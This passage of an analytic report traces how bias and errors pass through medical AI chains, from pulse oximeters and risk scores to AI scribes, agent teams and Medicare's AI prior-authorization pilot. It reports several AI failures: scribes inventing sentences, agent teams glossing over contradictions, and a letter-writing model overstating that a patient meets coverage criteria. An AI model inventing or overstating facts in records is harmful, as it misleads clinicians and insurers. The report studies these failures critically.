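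The average error in pulse oximeter readings is small. *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022) found that readings were 1.71 percentage points too high across all patients, 2.47 points too high for Asian patients and 2.60 points too high for Black patients. The differences between groups grew as readings fell. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* cites a study by Crooks and colleagues of COVID-19 patients whose true saturation was between 85% and 89%. The oximeters overestimated it by an average of 2.4 points in white patients, 3.9 in Black patients and 5.8 in Asian patients. With those errors, a true saturation of 88% would appear as 90.4% in a white patient, 91.9% in a Black patient and 93.8% in an Asian patient. An alarm set to sound at 91% or below would sound only for the white patient.

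A small difference in average error can produce a large difference in missed cases. In *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children*, the average error was 3.5 points for white children and 4.3 for Black children, but hidden hypoxaemia occurred in 5.8% of white children's readings and 9.6% of Black children's.

Estimates of the gap in hidden hypoxaemia between Black and white patients vary. The best-known study, by Sjoding and colleagues, found it nearly three times as often in Black patients. Henry and colleagues estimated its probability at 6.2% for Black patients and 3.6% for white patients, according to the review *Impacts of Skin Color and Hypoxemia on Noninvasive Assessment*.

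These ratios aren't directly comparable because, as *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation* explains, some studies divide missed cases by all patients, some by patients with normal readings, and some by patients whose oxygen was truly low. Only the last measure corresponds to equal opportunity, because it shows how often the device misses a patient who needs help. The direction of the error is much more certain than its size. Of the 18 retrospective clinical studies in that review, 17 found some inaccuracy related to ethnicity, and the exception had only 194 patients.

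A hospital can't solve the problem by subtracting a fixed amount from every Black patient's reading, because the error changes with the oxygen level and race is only a rough guide to skin colour. Readings for Black patients also vary more, and subtraction would lower the average error without reducing this variation. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found that in American veterans' hospitals, even after an oximeter had agreed with a blood test, its next normal reading was less trustworthy for a Black patient than for a white one.

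### When the reading feeds a score or a model

Sleep clinics grade sleep apnoea by counting how often a person's breathing weakens or stops. Some counting rules include an event only if oxygen also falls by a set amount. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a study in which oxygen-based scoring identified about 20% fewer of the events visible in airflow recordings for Black participants than for white participants. Part of that gap could reflect real differences in how far people's oxygen falls, rather than sensor error. If a patient would have 18 events an hour with accurate scoring, a 20% undercount gives about 14, below the usual threshold of 15 for moderate apnoea. The next doctor then sees "mild" and has no reason to suspect the sensor.

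The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), an intensive-care score that gives points for failing organs, including the lungs, can overstate Black patients' risk of death. In *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, Miller, Han and colleagues (2021) studied 95,549 patients and found that Black patients died less often than white patients with the same score. Inflated oxygen readings would have the opposite effect, giving Black patients too few points and understating their risk, so they do not appear to be the score's main problem. Some plans for rationing intensive care in a crisis would give Black patients lower priority because their scores make them appear less likely to survive than they are.

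Something else in the score or its use must therefore outweigh any effect of the oximeter. That effect may be small where staff use blood tests to score lung function. If the two errors do partly cancel, a hospital that bought better oximeters without rechecking the score could make the score's overestimate worse.

Whether a score appears biased also depends on how bias is measured. *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems* cites a study of 166,751 intensive-care patients in which SOFA and two other scores, including a version of APACHE, predicted too many deaths among Black and Hispanic patients. *A Racially Unbiased, Machine Learning Approach to Prediction of Mortality* found no evidence of racial bias in APACHE or its own model, but did find bias in two older scores. That paper tested for equal opportunity, which here means that a score identifies the same share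 of the patients who die in each group. A score can meet that condition and still overstate the risk for patients who survive, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

A prediction model can also learn about race from a biased sensor. *Bias in vital signs?* trained models to infer patients' ethnicity from their heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen saturation. The models scored 0.72 with oximeter readings and 0.60 with readings from an arterial line, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Removing race from a model's inputs therefore doesn't remove all the racial information.

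Some chains add a model that estimates the result of a blood test from the oximeter reading. In *Machine learning based algorithms to impute PaO2 from SpO2 values*, the neural network's typical error was about 5% larger for Black patients than for white patients. That figure combines overestimates with underestimates, so readers can't tell from it whether a later score would favour one group.

A later model can also reduce the bias. *Contactless Oxygen Monitoring with Gated Transformer* (2022) used radio signals to record people's breathing and trained a model to estimate their blood oxygen from it. The model learned from oximeter readings, but its estimates differed less between Black and white people than the readings did. Breathing carries no direct information about skin colour, so the model had little way to reproduce an error that depends on it. But the researchers also used oximeter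 readings as their reference, so the smaller difference doesn't prove that the estimates were accurate for either group.

### From the reading to the ventilator

Patients with hidden hypoxaemia tend to do worse. *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements* (Wong, Charpignon and colleagues, 2021) examined the association of hidden hypoxaemia with organ dysfunction and death. But these patients may also be sicker in other ways, so an association can't establish that the misleading reading harmed them. The review *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* found the evidence on racial differences in clinical outcomes insufficient for firm conclusions.

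Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, followed the error one step further, to doctors' decisions about mechanical ventilation. They used the records of 37,222 intensive-care admissions across the United States and 4,897 at a Boston hospital. Their method asks how the treatment of Black patients would change if their oxygen measurements were those of comparable white patients and everything else about them stayed the same. In simplified form, the effect is

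E[Y(Black, M_Black)] − E[Y(Black, M_white)].

Y is the treatment, E is its average, and M stands for the oximeter reading, the blood test and the difference between them. In both terms, laboratory results and other vital signs keep the values they would have for Black patients.

| | Hospitals across the US | Boston hospital |
|---|---:|---:|
| Effect on the share of patients ventilated, in points | −0.21 | −0.46 |
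| Effect on the length of ventilation, in hours | +2.3 | +7.4 |

The effect on who received ventilation was very small, about two to five fewer Black patients in every thousand. Doctors may have corrected for misleading readings by considering other signs of illness. The effect on how long ventilation lasted was larger, and in both datasets it was pronounced among patients whose reading was 90–95% but whose true saturation was 10 to 20 points lower. Zhang and colleagues don't know why ventilation lasted longer but mention racial differences in end-of-life care as one possibility.

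The study may understate the harm because it included only patients who had at least one blood test close to an oximeter reading, which gave doctors a chance to discover the error. It would miss patients who had no blood test because their oximeter readings were reassuring. M also includes the patient's true oxygen level, so some of the effect could come from real differences in health. The estimated disparity depends on the method too, and could change direction when Zhang and colleagues left out the other measurements taken after admission, as some earlier research had done.

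### What regulators ask of manufacturers

In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended, but didn't require, that manufacturers test oximeters on people with a range of skin tones. Sleep Review describes an analysis of the summaries that the FDA publishes when it clears a device. Only 25% of those since 2016 contained any of 17 terms related to race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1% before the recommendation.

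The FDA first warned about the accuracy of pulse oximeters in 2021, according to MedTech Dive. In January 2025 it published stronger recommendations in a draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*. Under the draft, manufacturers would test more people and classify their skin with a standard colour scale, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The FDA also offered to review new labels within about 30 days if a manufacturer could show that an existing device works comparably across skin tones. The document was still a draft in April 2026, and even a final version would not bind manufacturers.

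Some new devices have undergone such testing. Pennic (2026), in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*, reports a root-mean-square error of 1.6% across diverse skin tones. This measure treats readings that are too high and too low alike, so a buyer would also need the average error for each group. Better sensors won't correct the old readings, which hospitals will continue to train models on for years.

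### When cost stands in for need

A model that uses accurate measurements can still be unfair because of the outcome it predicts. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues studied a model that selected American patients for programmes offering extra help with complex illnesses. The model predicted each patient's future health-care costs as a proxy for need. But the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

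Suppose two equally ill patients each need $10,000 of care, but the second has trouble getting appointments and receives only $6,000 worth. A model that predicts both bills perfectly will still rank the second patient as less needy. An auditor who compares the predictions with the bills will find no error. The real model likewise predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients.

Most of this harm came from a single flaw, the choice of cost as the outcome to predict. The next stage turned a difference in scores into a decision about who received help. Adding more models after the first would not have helped unless one of them used other evidence of how ill the patients were.

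Researchers have since tested whether developers could detect such a problem before building a model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) introduced a measure called AEquity, which estimates how many examples a model needs to learn the patterns in each group's data. If the estimates differ for Black and white patients with the same label, the label may describe different kinds of patients in the two groups.

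The researchers applied AEquity to 1,024 patients from an insurance-claims dataset. Among those at high risk of large total costs, the groups differed by 0.47 on its logarithmic scale, so one group needed nearly 40% more examples than the other. When the researchers instead labelled patients by their number of active chronic conditions, the difference was no longer statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.16). Among low-risk patients, the new label reduced the difference but didn't remove it.

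This test compares patients' data, but it doesn't measure how many more Black patients would receive help or whether that help would improve their health. Counting the chronic conditions in patients' records also misses any that haven't been diagnosed, so a patient who rarely sees a doctor can look healthy by that measure too.

The same study tested image models that miss disease in chest X-rays more often when patients are Black or Hispanic or have Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Using AEquity to decide which additional X-rays to collect reduced performance gaps by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the diagnosis. Developers now give image models like these to agents as tools, so any remaining bias can enter a longer chain.

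### A chest X-ray agent examined stage by stage

In *DUCX*, Xu, Jin and Li (2026) audited MedRAX, an agent that answers multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. A language model reads each question and calls specialised tools that, for example, classify diseases, outline organs (segmentation) or write reports. The researchers ran the agent with five language models on 2,500 questions from published cases and 2,000 that they generated from hospital X-rays and reports. They compared men with women and people under 60 with older people, but didn't test for racial bias.

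The audit divides bias inside the agent into three kinds:

- Tool bias is the difference in accuracy between two groups, counting only the cases in which the agent used a particular tool.
- Routing bias is a difference in the order of tools. For each group, the researchers calculated how often the agent went from one tool to each of the others, and then subtracted one group's table of probabilities from the other's.
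- Reasoning bias is a difference in the final written answers, such as their quality as judged by another model, or how often they contain words like "might" and "possibly".

Overall accuracy differed little between groups, but the gap in equalized odds was much larger. The table gives the results by age on the published cases for four of the models, in percentage points with confidence intervals.

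| Model | Accuracy gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ministral 3 8B | 1.9 (0.1–5.3) | 12.1 (4.9–22.0) |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 2.1 (0.1–6.0) | 20.8 (8.9–33.7) |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.6 (0.1–6.1) | 11.0 (5.1–19.8) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.4 (0.1–6.0) | 9.9 (4.9–17.2) |

The largest equalized-odds gap, 20.79 points, could plausibly be as small as 9 or as large as 34. The researchers measured the size of each gap and ignored its direction, so even random differences count as positive, and an interval that stays above zero doesn't prove bias.

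The gap is also hard to interpret because of how the audit defines the correct answer. Equalized odds usually compares groups on a meaningful outcome, such as having pneumonia. The audit uses the correct option's position in a list of six, so it appears to compare how often the agent picks, say, option C when C is correct. Because option C is a different diagnosis in each question, the gap could be large even if the agent doesn't miss any particular disease more often in one group.

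The most striking result is an accuracy gap of up to 50 percentage points between groups when the agent used the segmentation tool. This is the largest gap across several models and comparisons, and Xu and colleagues give no confidence interval for it. If an agent rarely calls a tool, a few cases can produce such a gap, such as two correct answers out of two for women and one out of two for men. The agent also chose when to use the tool. If it used the tool mainly for difficult images in one group and easy images in the other, accuracy would differ even if the tool worked equally well for both.

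Segmentation had the largest gaps on the published cases, where the disease classifier's gaps were close to zero. On the hospital X-rays, a tool for displaying images had the largest gaps. A hospital would therefore have to repeat the audit on its own patients to find out which tool to repair.

Routes differed more by gender than by age. The agent also tended to make repeated calls to the tool that locates a finding in the image when the patient was male or older, which may mean that those cases were harder for it. In the written answers on the published cases, Qwen3-VL averaged 5.3 more hedging words for one gender than for the other, but the interval ran from almost zero to 14. A few very long answers could explain this wide range.

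The three kinds of bias have different units, so they can't be added up to explain the final gap. The audit also doesn't compare the agent's fairness with that of a single model, so it can't establish whether the chain added bias or passed on what its tools and language model already had. Developers could test each possible source of bias it identifies by replacing a tool or fixing the route and then measuring the final gap again.

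### False consensus in medical teams

Developers have built teams of AI agents that imitate the meetings in which hospital specialists discuss difficult cases. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, examined six of these designs with a method called MedAgentAudit. In most of the designs, several agents give opinions, another agent combines them, and the discussion continues if the agents disagree. All agents in a team used the same model, such as GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash.

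The audit covered 14,400 cases, but these were repeated runs on about 600 questions. Each design answered 100 questions from each of six medical test sets with four different models. Three of the sets had written questions and three had questions about images.

Working in teams made little difference to the models' accuracy on average. Single models answered 73.7% of all questions correctly, while the six team designs averaged between 70.2% and 74.3%. Compared with the same model working alone on the same test set, teams did better in 57 cases, worse in 70 and the same in 17. The largest gain was 10 points and the largest loss was 14. Each comparison used only 100 questions, so many of the smaller differences are probably due to chance.

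A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, read the discussions and looked for ten kinds of failure:

| Failure | Share of cases |
|---|---:|
| An agent repeated its first view without adding or checking evidence | 98.42% |
| An agent didn't use the knowledge its specialist role called for | 42.73% |
| The final decision relied on an agent's role or style instead of evidence | 28.76% |
| The team changed its conclusion between rounds without new information | 18.53% |
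| An agent made an observation that the case didn't support | 16.63% |
| The team accepted an answer despite contradictory reasons for it | 5.48% |
| An incorrect consensus overrode a correct minority | 5.11% |

The table omits three of the ten. The percentages have different denominators because some failures can occur only in certain designs or after more than one round.

In one case, an agent looked at an image of tissue and chose the correct answer, but mistook a label for a surgical clamp. The other agents accepted this mistake as fact, and the team eventually agreed on a wrong answer. In another case, three specialists chose the same option using incompatible rules for staging cancer, and the agent that combined their views dismissed the conflict as a difference in terminology. In either case, a doctor who saw only the unanimous result would not have known about the problem.

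Discussion sometimes helped. One reviewing agent pointed out that 30 attempts at a procedure were too few to dismiss two serious errors, and asked whether the researchers had measured anything besides success. It changed the course of the discussion by returning to the evidence.

The 98.42% figure is little help in identifying wrong answers, because the teams answered most questions correctly and agents must often have repeated correct views. Repetition matters mainly because it shouldn't make a doctor more confident. Three agents that restate one reading of an X-ray provide no more evidence than the first agent did.

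Reliance on authority rose from 35.3% the first time a team combined its opinions to 63.2% the second time and 68.8% the third. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a bias that grows with further discussion. But teams usually stop when they agree, so the later rounds contain the most disputed cases. Neglected contradictions occurred in 53.2% of second-round summaries but in only 5.48% of all cases, so at most about one case in ten can have reached a second summary. The failure rate could rise simply because the easy cases had ended, as can happen when a single success curve mixes easy and hard tasks.

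The 5.11% figure for overruled minorities also has too broad a denominator, because it includes many cases with no correct minority for an incorrect consensus to override. In the second and third rounds, when teams were still combining opinions, the rate was between 17% and 19%.

The automatic auditor made mistakes too. Medical experts reviewed 200 failures it flagged and 200 checks it passed. They rejected 48 of the flags and found six failures it missed. It was less reliable on unsupported observations, where the published scores imply that the experts upheld only 13 of 20 flags. The percentages are therefore estimates, and they are less certain for failures that require medical judgement.

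MedAgentAudit identifies a way for bias to persist. If the first agent misreads images from one group of patients more often, and later agents discuss its descriptions without looking at the images again, the team will usually keep the errors. MedAgentAudit didn't compare groups of patients, however, so it provides no evidence about group bias.

### Advice that arrives during a diagnosis

If agents rarely correct one another, a doctor might step in during the discussion. Liu, Mehta and colleagues (2026) simulated such interventions with GPT-4.1 in *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions*. One agent played a patient. Another played a doctor, who asked questions for ten turns and could then consult a specialist agent for five more. Other agents supplied test results and advice. An AI agent that knew the correct diagnosis wrote the "human" advice, and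 no humans took part.

The researchers first ran all 214 cases without hints and recorded the doctor agent's best diagnosis after every turn. They then inserted a correct or wrong hint at points where the diagnosis had changed sharply from one turn to the next. In the main comparison, accuracy was 50% without hints, 56% with a correct hint, and 60% when the correct hint came with reasons. Wrong hints lowered it to 48%.

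Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more in another test, which used 25 cases with a sharp change in both the patient and specialist conversations. Accuracy fell from 60% to 32%, a loss of seven cases, when the wrong hint came during the patient interview. When it came during the discussion with the specialist, accuracy fell to 40% or 48%, depending on whether the hint included reasons. Liu and colleagues understate these results in their summary, where they report a loss of only "up to 6%".

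The summary also overstates the benefit of good advice, which it puts at up to 40%. That figure appears to come from comparisons with a baseline accuracy of 19%. In one of them, even wrong advice seemed to raise accuracy to 44%, which makes little sense if both figures describe the same cases. A 19% success rate isn't possible with the stated 25 cases, but it matches four out of 21, the number of cases in a different test. In the comparisons with a plausible baseline, the largest gain was 16 points.

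The hints also changed how the agents worked. After wrong hints, the doctor agent ordered more tests and disagreed more often with the specialist. After correct hints, it more often settled on a diagnosis early and sometimes skipped the specialist. That saves time when the hint is right, but a real doctor wouldn't know the answer in advance, and deciding early would leave less chance to discover a mistake.

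These results are the reverse of those in the physician trials, where wrong advice from an AI misled people. If a doctor and a team of agents each tend to accept the other's suggestions, their agreement provides less assurance than two independent opinions would.

Liu and colleagues also compared patients by gender. After a wrong hint without reasons, the doctor agent correctly diagnosed 61.5% of female patients and 37.0% of male patients. When the wrong hint came with reasons, the figures were 48.1% and 46.2%. The percentages imply only about 26 patients of each gender, so the first gap may well be due to chance.

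## Health care: from the spoken visit to the coverage decision

In the clinic example, the patient with the bad knee does not get her scan because a transcript leaves out one sentence. Researchers have measured how well speech recognisers work for different groups and have begun to count the mistakes in AI-written notes. There is much less public evidence about the later stages, where an insurer or a government contractor decides what to pay for.

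### Who the speech recogniser mishears

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. On average, the systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The error rate for Black speakers was still about twice as high when both groups said identical short phrases, so the main problem was how the systems handled the sounds, not the speakers' grammar or vocabulary. Companies have since replaced those systems, and the interviews weren't medical, so the study is better evidence that such gaps occur than of how large they are now.

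A recogniser can also write fluent sentences that nobody spoke. *Careless Whisper* (2024) tested a 2023 version of OpenAI's Whisper on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained an invented phrase or sentence, and 38% of the inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence. Transcripts contained inventions 1.7% of the time for people with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. Inventions were more common in recordings with long pauses, which are frequent in aphasia.

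A gap of half a percentage point per recording grows over a visit. If a visit consists of 50 such recordings and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one transcript contains invented text is about 58% for a patient with aphasia and 45% for a patient without it.

Both studies measured group bias directly, but only in transcripts. Neither followed the errors into patients' treatment.

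### What an AI scribe adds and leaves out

An AI scribe records a visit and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor edits and signs. For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Asgari and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check 12,999 sentences in 450 notes that language models wrote from transcripts. The models invented something in 1.47% of these sentences. Of all the sentences in the transcripts, 3.45% contained information that the notes should have included but left out. The clinicians rated 44% of the inventions and 17% of the omissions as major, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected.

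Those rates imply about one major fabrication for every five notes. The rates combine results from many prompts and designs, some much better than others. The study also started from written transcripts, so any speech recognition errors would be additional.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial of two commercial scribes with 238 physicians. The physicians reported that clinically significant mistakes occurred "occasionally", most commonly omissions and wrong pronouns. They could report only the mistakes they noticed, and an omission is easy to overlook because there is nothing on the page to correct.

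Notes also contained mistakes before AI scribes. In a 2020 survey by Bell and colleagues, 21% of patients who had read a visit note reported a mistake in it, and 42% of those who reported one considered it serious. An error amplification factor for scribes should therefore use notes by unaided clinicians as its baseline. The survey results can't serve as that baseline because patients and clinicians count different things as mistakes.

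How a patient's accent affects the final note has mostly been inferred from tests of speech recognition. A note-writing model may use context to repair a misheard word, or it may turn a garbled passage into a plausible sentence. A clinic could measure the effect by comparing recordings with signed notes for each group of patients.

### How a sentence becomes a diagnosis and a bill

If the note in the clinic example lists a possible cartilage tear as a definite one, the diagnosis enters the billing codes and the patient's history. The next clinician, or a model that summarises her record, may then treat it as fact.

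Copying helps keep such entries in the record. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) analysed about 104 million notes from one American health system and found that half of the text duplicated earlier notes about the same patient. If a diagnosis appears in six notes and five of them are copies, a model may still treat them as six pieces of evidence, which creates a false consensus within a single patient's record.

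A recorded diagnosis also affects payment. Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to the government's own Medicare insurance, receive more money for members with more serious recorded conditions. *Ambient AI scribes and the coding arms race*, a 2025 policy brief, cites one health system in Virginia that adopted an AI scribe. The system then recorded 14% more payment-raising diagnoses per visit, and a standard measure of physicians' billable work rose by 11%.

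The 14 extra diagnoses for every 100 recorded before the scribe could be real conditions that doctors had left out of the records, or they could be false. A before-and-after comparison at one health system can't show which, and other changes during the same period may have contributed to the increase. To find out, an auditor would have to compare a sample of the new codes with the recordings and the patients' test results.

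Records can also be wrong even when the total is correct, as the simulation of administrative tools suggested. Any disparate impact at this stage is inferred. If a scribe misses more of what one group of patients reports, those patients' records will contain fewer diagnoses and make them look healthier than they are. A model that uses the records to allocate care would then underestimate their needs, much like the model that used cost as a stand-in for need.

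### How the Medicare pilot reviews requests

Traditional Medicare insures Americans aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Until 2026 it rarely required doctors to get approval before treatment. In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) pilot in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot covers services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain. CMS assigned a technology company to each state.

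CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) describes the procedure. A doctor sends a request and supporting records to the company, either directly or through the contractor that processes the state's Medicare claims. The company uses AI and its own clinicians to compare the records with Medicare's coverage rules. It should normally decide within three days, or two in urgent cases. A doctor can also treat the patient without sending a request, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

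AI may approve a request without human involvement, but before the company refuses one, one of its clinicians must review the request and confirm that it doesn't meet the rules. If the doctor provides the treatment anyway, the claims contractor formally denies payment. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by the congressional watchdog, shows that the contractor follows the company's decision. So in practice, the last person to judge the medical evidence before a denial works for the company.

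This protection doesn't cover every way a request can fail. The company can dismiss a request that has an invalid insurance number or lacks billing details without anyone considering whether the patient needs the treatment. If a doctor treats first and doesn't send the requested records within 45 days, the contractor denies the claim. An upstream clerical error can therefore stop a payment before any clinician reviews the case.

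The clinician who reviews a refusal also can't see what the records leave out. The patient's doctor can correct an omission by sending more documents, as often as necessary, or by asking to speak with one of the company's clinicians.

*AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026) describes Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle whose doctors requested a steroid injection three times and were refused each time. Magnuson came to believe that AI alone had made the decision. CMS's rules required a clinician to confirm each refusal, but the published account doesn't establish whether one did.

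### Refusals, approvals and appeals

PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, citing Washington Post Intelligence, reports that about 62% of requests in Texas are approved on first submission and that the share rises to 84% after physicians at the review company, Cohere Health, examine the rest. If both percentages describe the same requests, physicians approved 22 of every 38 that the first stage had not. That is good evidence that they don't simply confirm the AI's result, but it also means that the first stage delayed many requests that Cohere's own physicians considered acceptable.

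Results in Washington State were very different. Virtix Health, which reviewed requests there, refused more than it approved in the first three months. Two of the pilot's companies together refused more than 20,000 requests. The digital-rights group EFF sued CMS for records of the pilot in March 2026 and later published about 1,000 pages of them.

In *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model*, its reply to critics, Virtix Health attributes most refusals to documents that don't yet meet Medicare's criteria. That explanation is plausible for a new programme, but a patient with an incomplete record may still have needed the treatment.

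A count of refusals also isn't a count of patients. Suppose 100 patients each need a treatment, and the company approves 60 on the first request and the other 40 on the second. It has refused 40 of 140 requests, or 29%, although every patient was eventually approved. Magnuson's case has the opposite effect, because one untreated patient accounts for three refusals.

Appeals so far provide little evidence about wrong refusals. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that a provider can appeal only after performing the treatment and submitting a claim. Someone has to risk an unpaid bill first, so many people with a good case will never appeal. According to Becker's *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*, the lawmakers complained in a letter to CMS that it had not released comprehensive data on the pilot, and they asked for figures that included appeals and overturned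 decisions.

The letter also mentions a 2018 government report, which found that Medicare Advantage plans overturned 75% of appealed denials. The same report found that patients and doctors appealed only about 1% of denials, and they probably chose the cases they expected to win, so the 75% figure is not an error rate for all denials.

### Why a wrong refusal can be profitable

CMS pays each company a share of the spending that its refusals avoid. To calculate the payment for each qualifying refusal, CMS starts with the average cost of the service, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for quality. The company earns nothing for a refusal that a resubmission or an appeal overturns. The contractors that normally review Medicare claims are reimbursed for the cost of their reviews instead, so they have no such financial stake in the result.

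Under the rule, the company does not profit from a wrong refusal that someone successfully challenges. But if the patient gives up, a wrong refusal earns the company as much as a correct one. The quality adjustment also encourages the company to be accurate and punctual, though according to EFF, low scores reduce payments by only 5–10%.

This incentive does not prove that any company refused care for financial gain. Companies also pay for the clinicians who confirm refusals, and CMS can withhold payments or demand changes.

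### Delays between organisations

Many of the pilot's best-documented problems arose at handoffs. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March 2026. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. The company for Arizona had made decisions without sending any letters to doctors or patients. CMS also questioned Virtix about blank or incomplete letters and its pattern of denials.

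The New Jersey company, Genzeon, took responsibility and said it had resolved most causes of the backlog. Zyter, in Arizona, said its problems were technical and had not affected its clinical reviews, but even a correct clinical decision does not help a patient if the doctor never receives it.

Virtix reports that its average turnaround fell from a peak of 8.97 days to 0.51 days by the eleventh week. Yet in an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that hospitals had previously completed in about two. These figures can both be true because an average turnaround for each request doesn't include the time a hospital spends collecting documents for another attempt. The claims contractor's system can also take 24–36 hours to create the tracking number that each request needs.

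Errors can also occur after an approval. OPB's *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (2026) reports that, according to a physician in central Washington, Medicare denied a claim after Virtix had approved the treatment. Only the contractor's system links Virtix's decision to the claim, so an audit of Virtix alone could record this case as a success.

In Ohio, the first failure was that the review software was not finished. EFF's records show that the company Innovaccer warned about a month before the launch that it had not fully tested its software. It planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready. That would avoid wrong refusals, but it would also approve bad requests, like the judge that approved almost every loan.

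### What happened to patients' care

Researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota compared health records from the six pilot states with those from the rest of the country. In the first half of 2026, patients in these states received 15% fewer steroid injections than expected, and use of the other services studied was nearly 20% lower, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). The drop was largest in the first three months and then shrank.

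The comparison with other states makes it likely that the pilot caused much of the fall, but it doesn't isolate the effect of AI. Doctors may have stopped requesting some treatments, and other treatments may have been waiting for letters. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. If most of it was wasteful, the pilot is working as intended.

The pilot's disparate impact is unknown. EFF asked CMS for any tests of the companies' systems for accuracy and bias, but none appear in EFF's list of the records released so far. CMS was still releasing records, so such tests may still exist. To measure disparate impact, CMS would need to publish first decisions, resubmissions and final outcomes by race, income and language. It would also need to count patients who gave up, because the final approval rate excludes them.

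Congress has not settled the pilot's future. In July 2026, the Senate voted 46–50 against considering a repeal. A House committee had approved a ban on funding the pilot a month earlier, but the bill stalled. A temporary spending law kept the pilot running until at least 11 December.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Private insurers have used prediction models in coverage decisions for longer. The tool nH Predict estimates how long a patient leaving hospital will need further care, for example in a nursing home, by comparing her with earlier patients. In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in 2023, families allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates to end payments for Medicare Advantage patients against their doctors' advice. UnitedHealth replies that the tool only guides care planning and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria.

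The complaint alleges that nH Predict has an error rate of over 90%, based on the share of appeals that patients win. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At that rate, 1,000 denials would lead to two appeals, and if both succeeded, that would be almost no evidence about the other 998 denials.

In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims, mostly because federal Medicare law overrides them. The judge let the other two, for breach of contract and breach of good faith, proceed because UnitedHealth had told members in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The judge did not decide whether the model had caused any wrongful denial.

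*Refusal of Recovery*, a 2024 report by a US Senate subcommittee, provides better evidence of a change in outcomes. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating more of its reviews. The timing suggests that the model may have contributed, but the figures don't separate its effect from changes in policy or in the patients who applied.

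If the families are right, most of this harm came from one part of the chain, where staff treated an estimate as a limit. The lawsuit concerns wrongful denials in general and doesn't address whether they fell more heavily on one group. Data on UnitedHealth's decisions by race or income are not public, so any disparate impact is unknown.

### When AI writes to AI

A clinic can use its own model to write requests. The model reads the patient's record and the insurer's criteria, then drafts a letter that addresses each criterion. This can help patients whose doctors would have left something out, the problem Virtix blames for most of its refusals.

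The letter can overstate how well the patient meets the criteria. If a note records that a doctor recommended physiotherapy, the model writing the letter might state that physiotherapy failed. The insurer's model can compare that statement with the criteria, but it can find the mistake only if it also receives the original note and checks it.

Suppose 80 of 100 patients qualify for a scan. When busy staff write the letters, the insurer approves 60 of the 80 and 5 of the other 20. When AI writes them, the insurer approves 78 of the 80 and 15 of the other 20. Eighteen more qualified patients get their scans, but the share of approvals that are correct falls from 92% to 84%. An insurer that notices the fall may demand more documents, and clinics may respond with more automation. This feedback loop could raise costs for insurers and clinics without making the decisions more accurate.

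Unlimited resubmission could make it easier to get an unqualified request approved. If each submission had an independent 10% chance of approval, the request would have a 41% chance of approval within five attempts. Repeated reviews by the same model are unlikely to be independent, so the real figure could be much lower. There is little direct evidence from exchanges between clinics' and insurers' models.

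Any disparate impact of these exchanges is also inferred. Clinics that can't afford a good letter-writing model may receive more refusals, and their patients may be poorer than average. The Medicare pilot could widen this gap. Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* explains that the pilot exempts providers from review for a year if their average approval rate is at least 80%. Well-staffed clinics may reach that threshold through better paperwork, while a clinic with equally needy patients but fewer staff continues to submit every request.

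## Welfare, policing, hiring and housing

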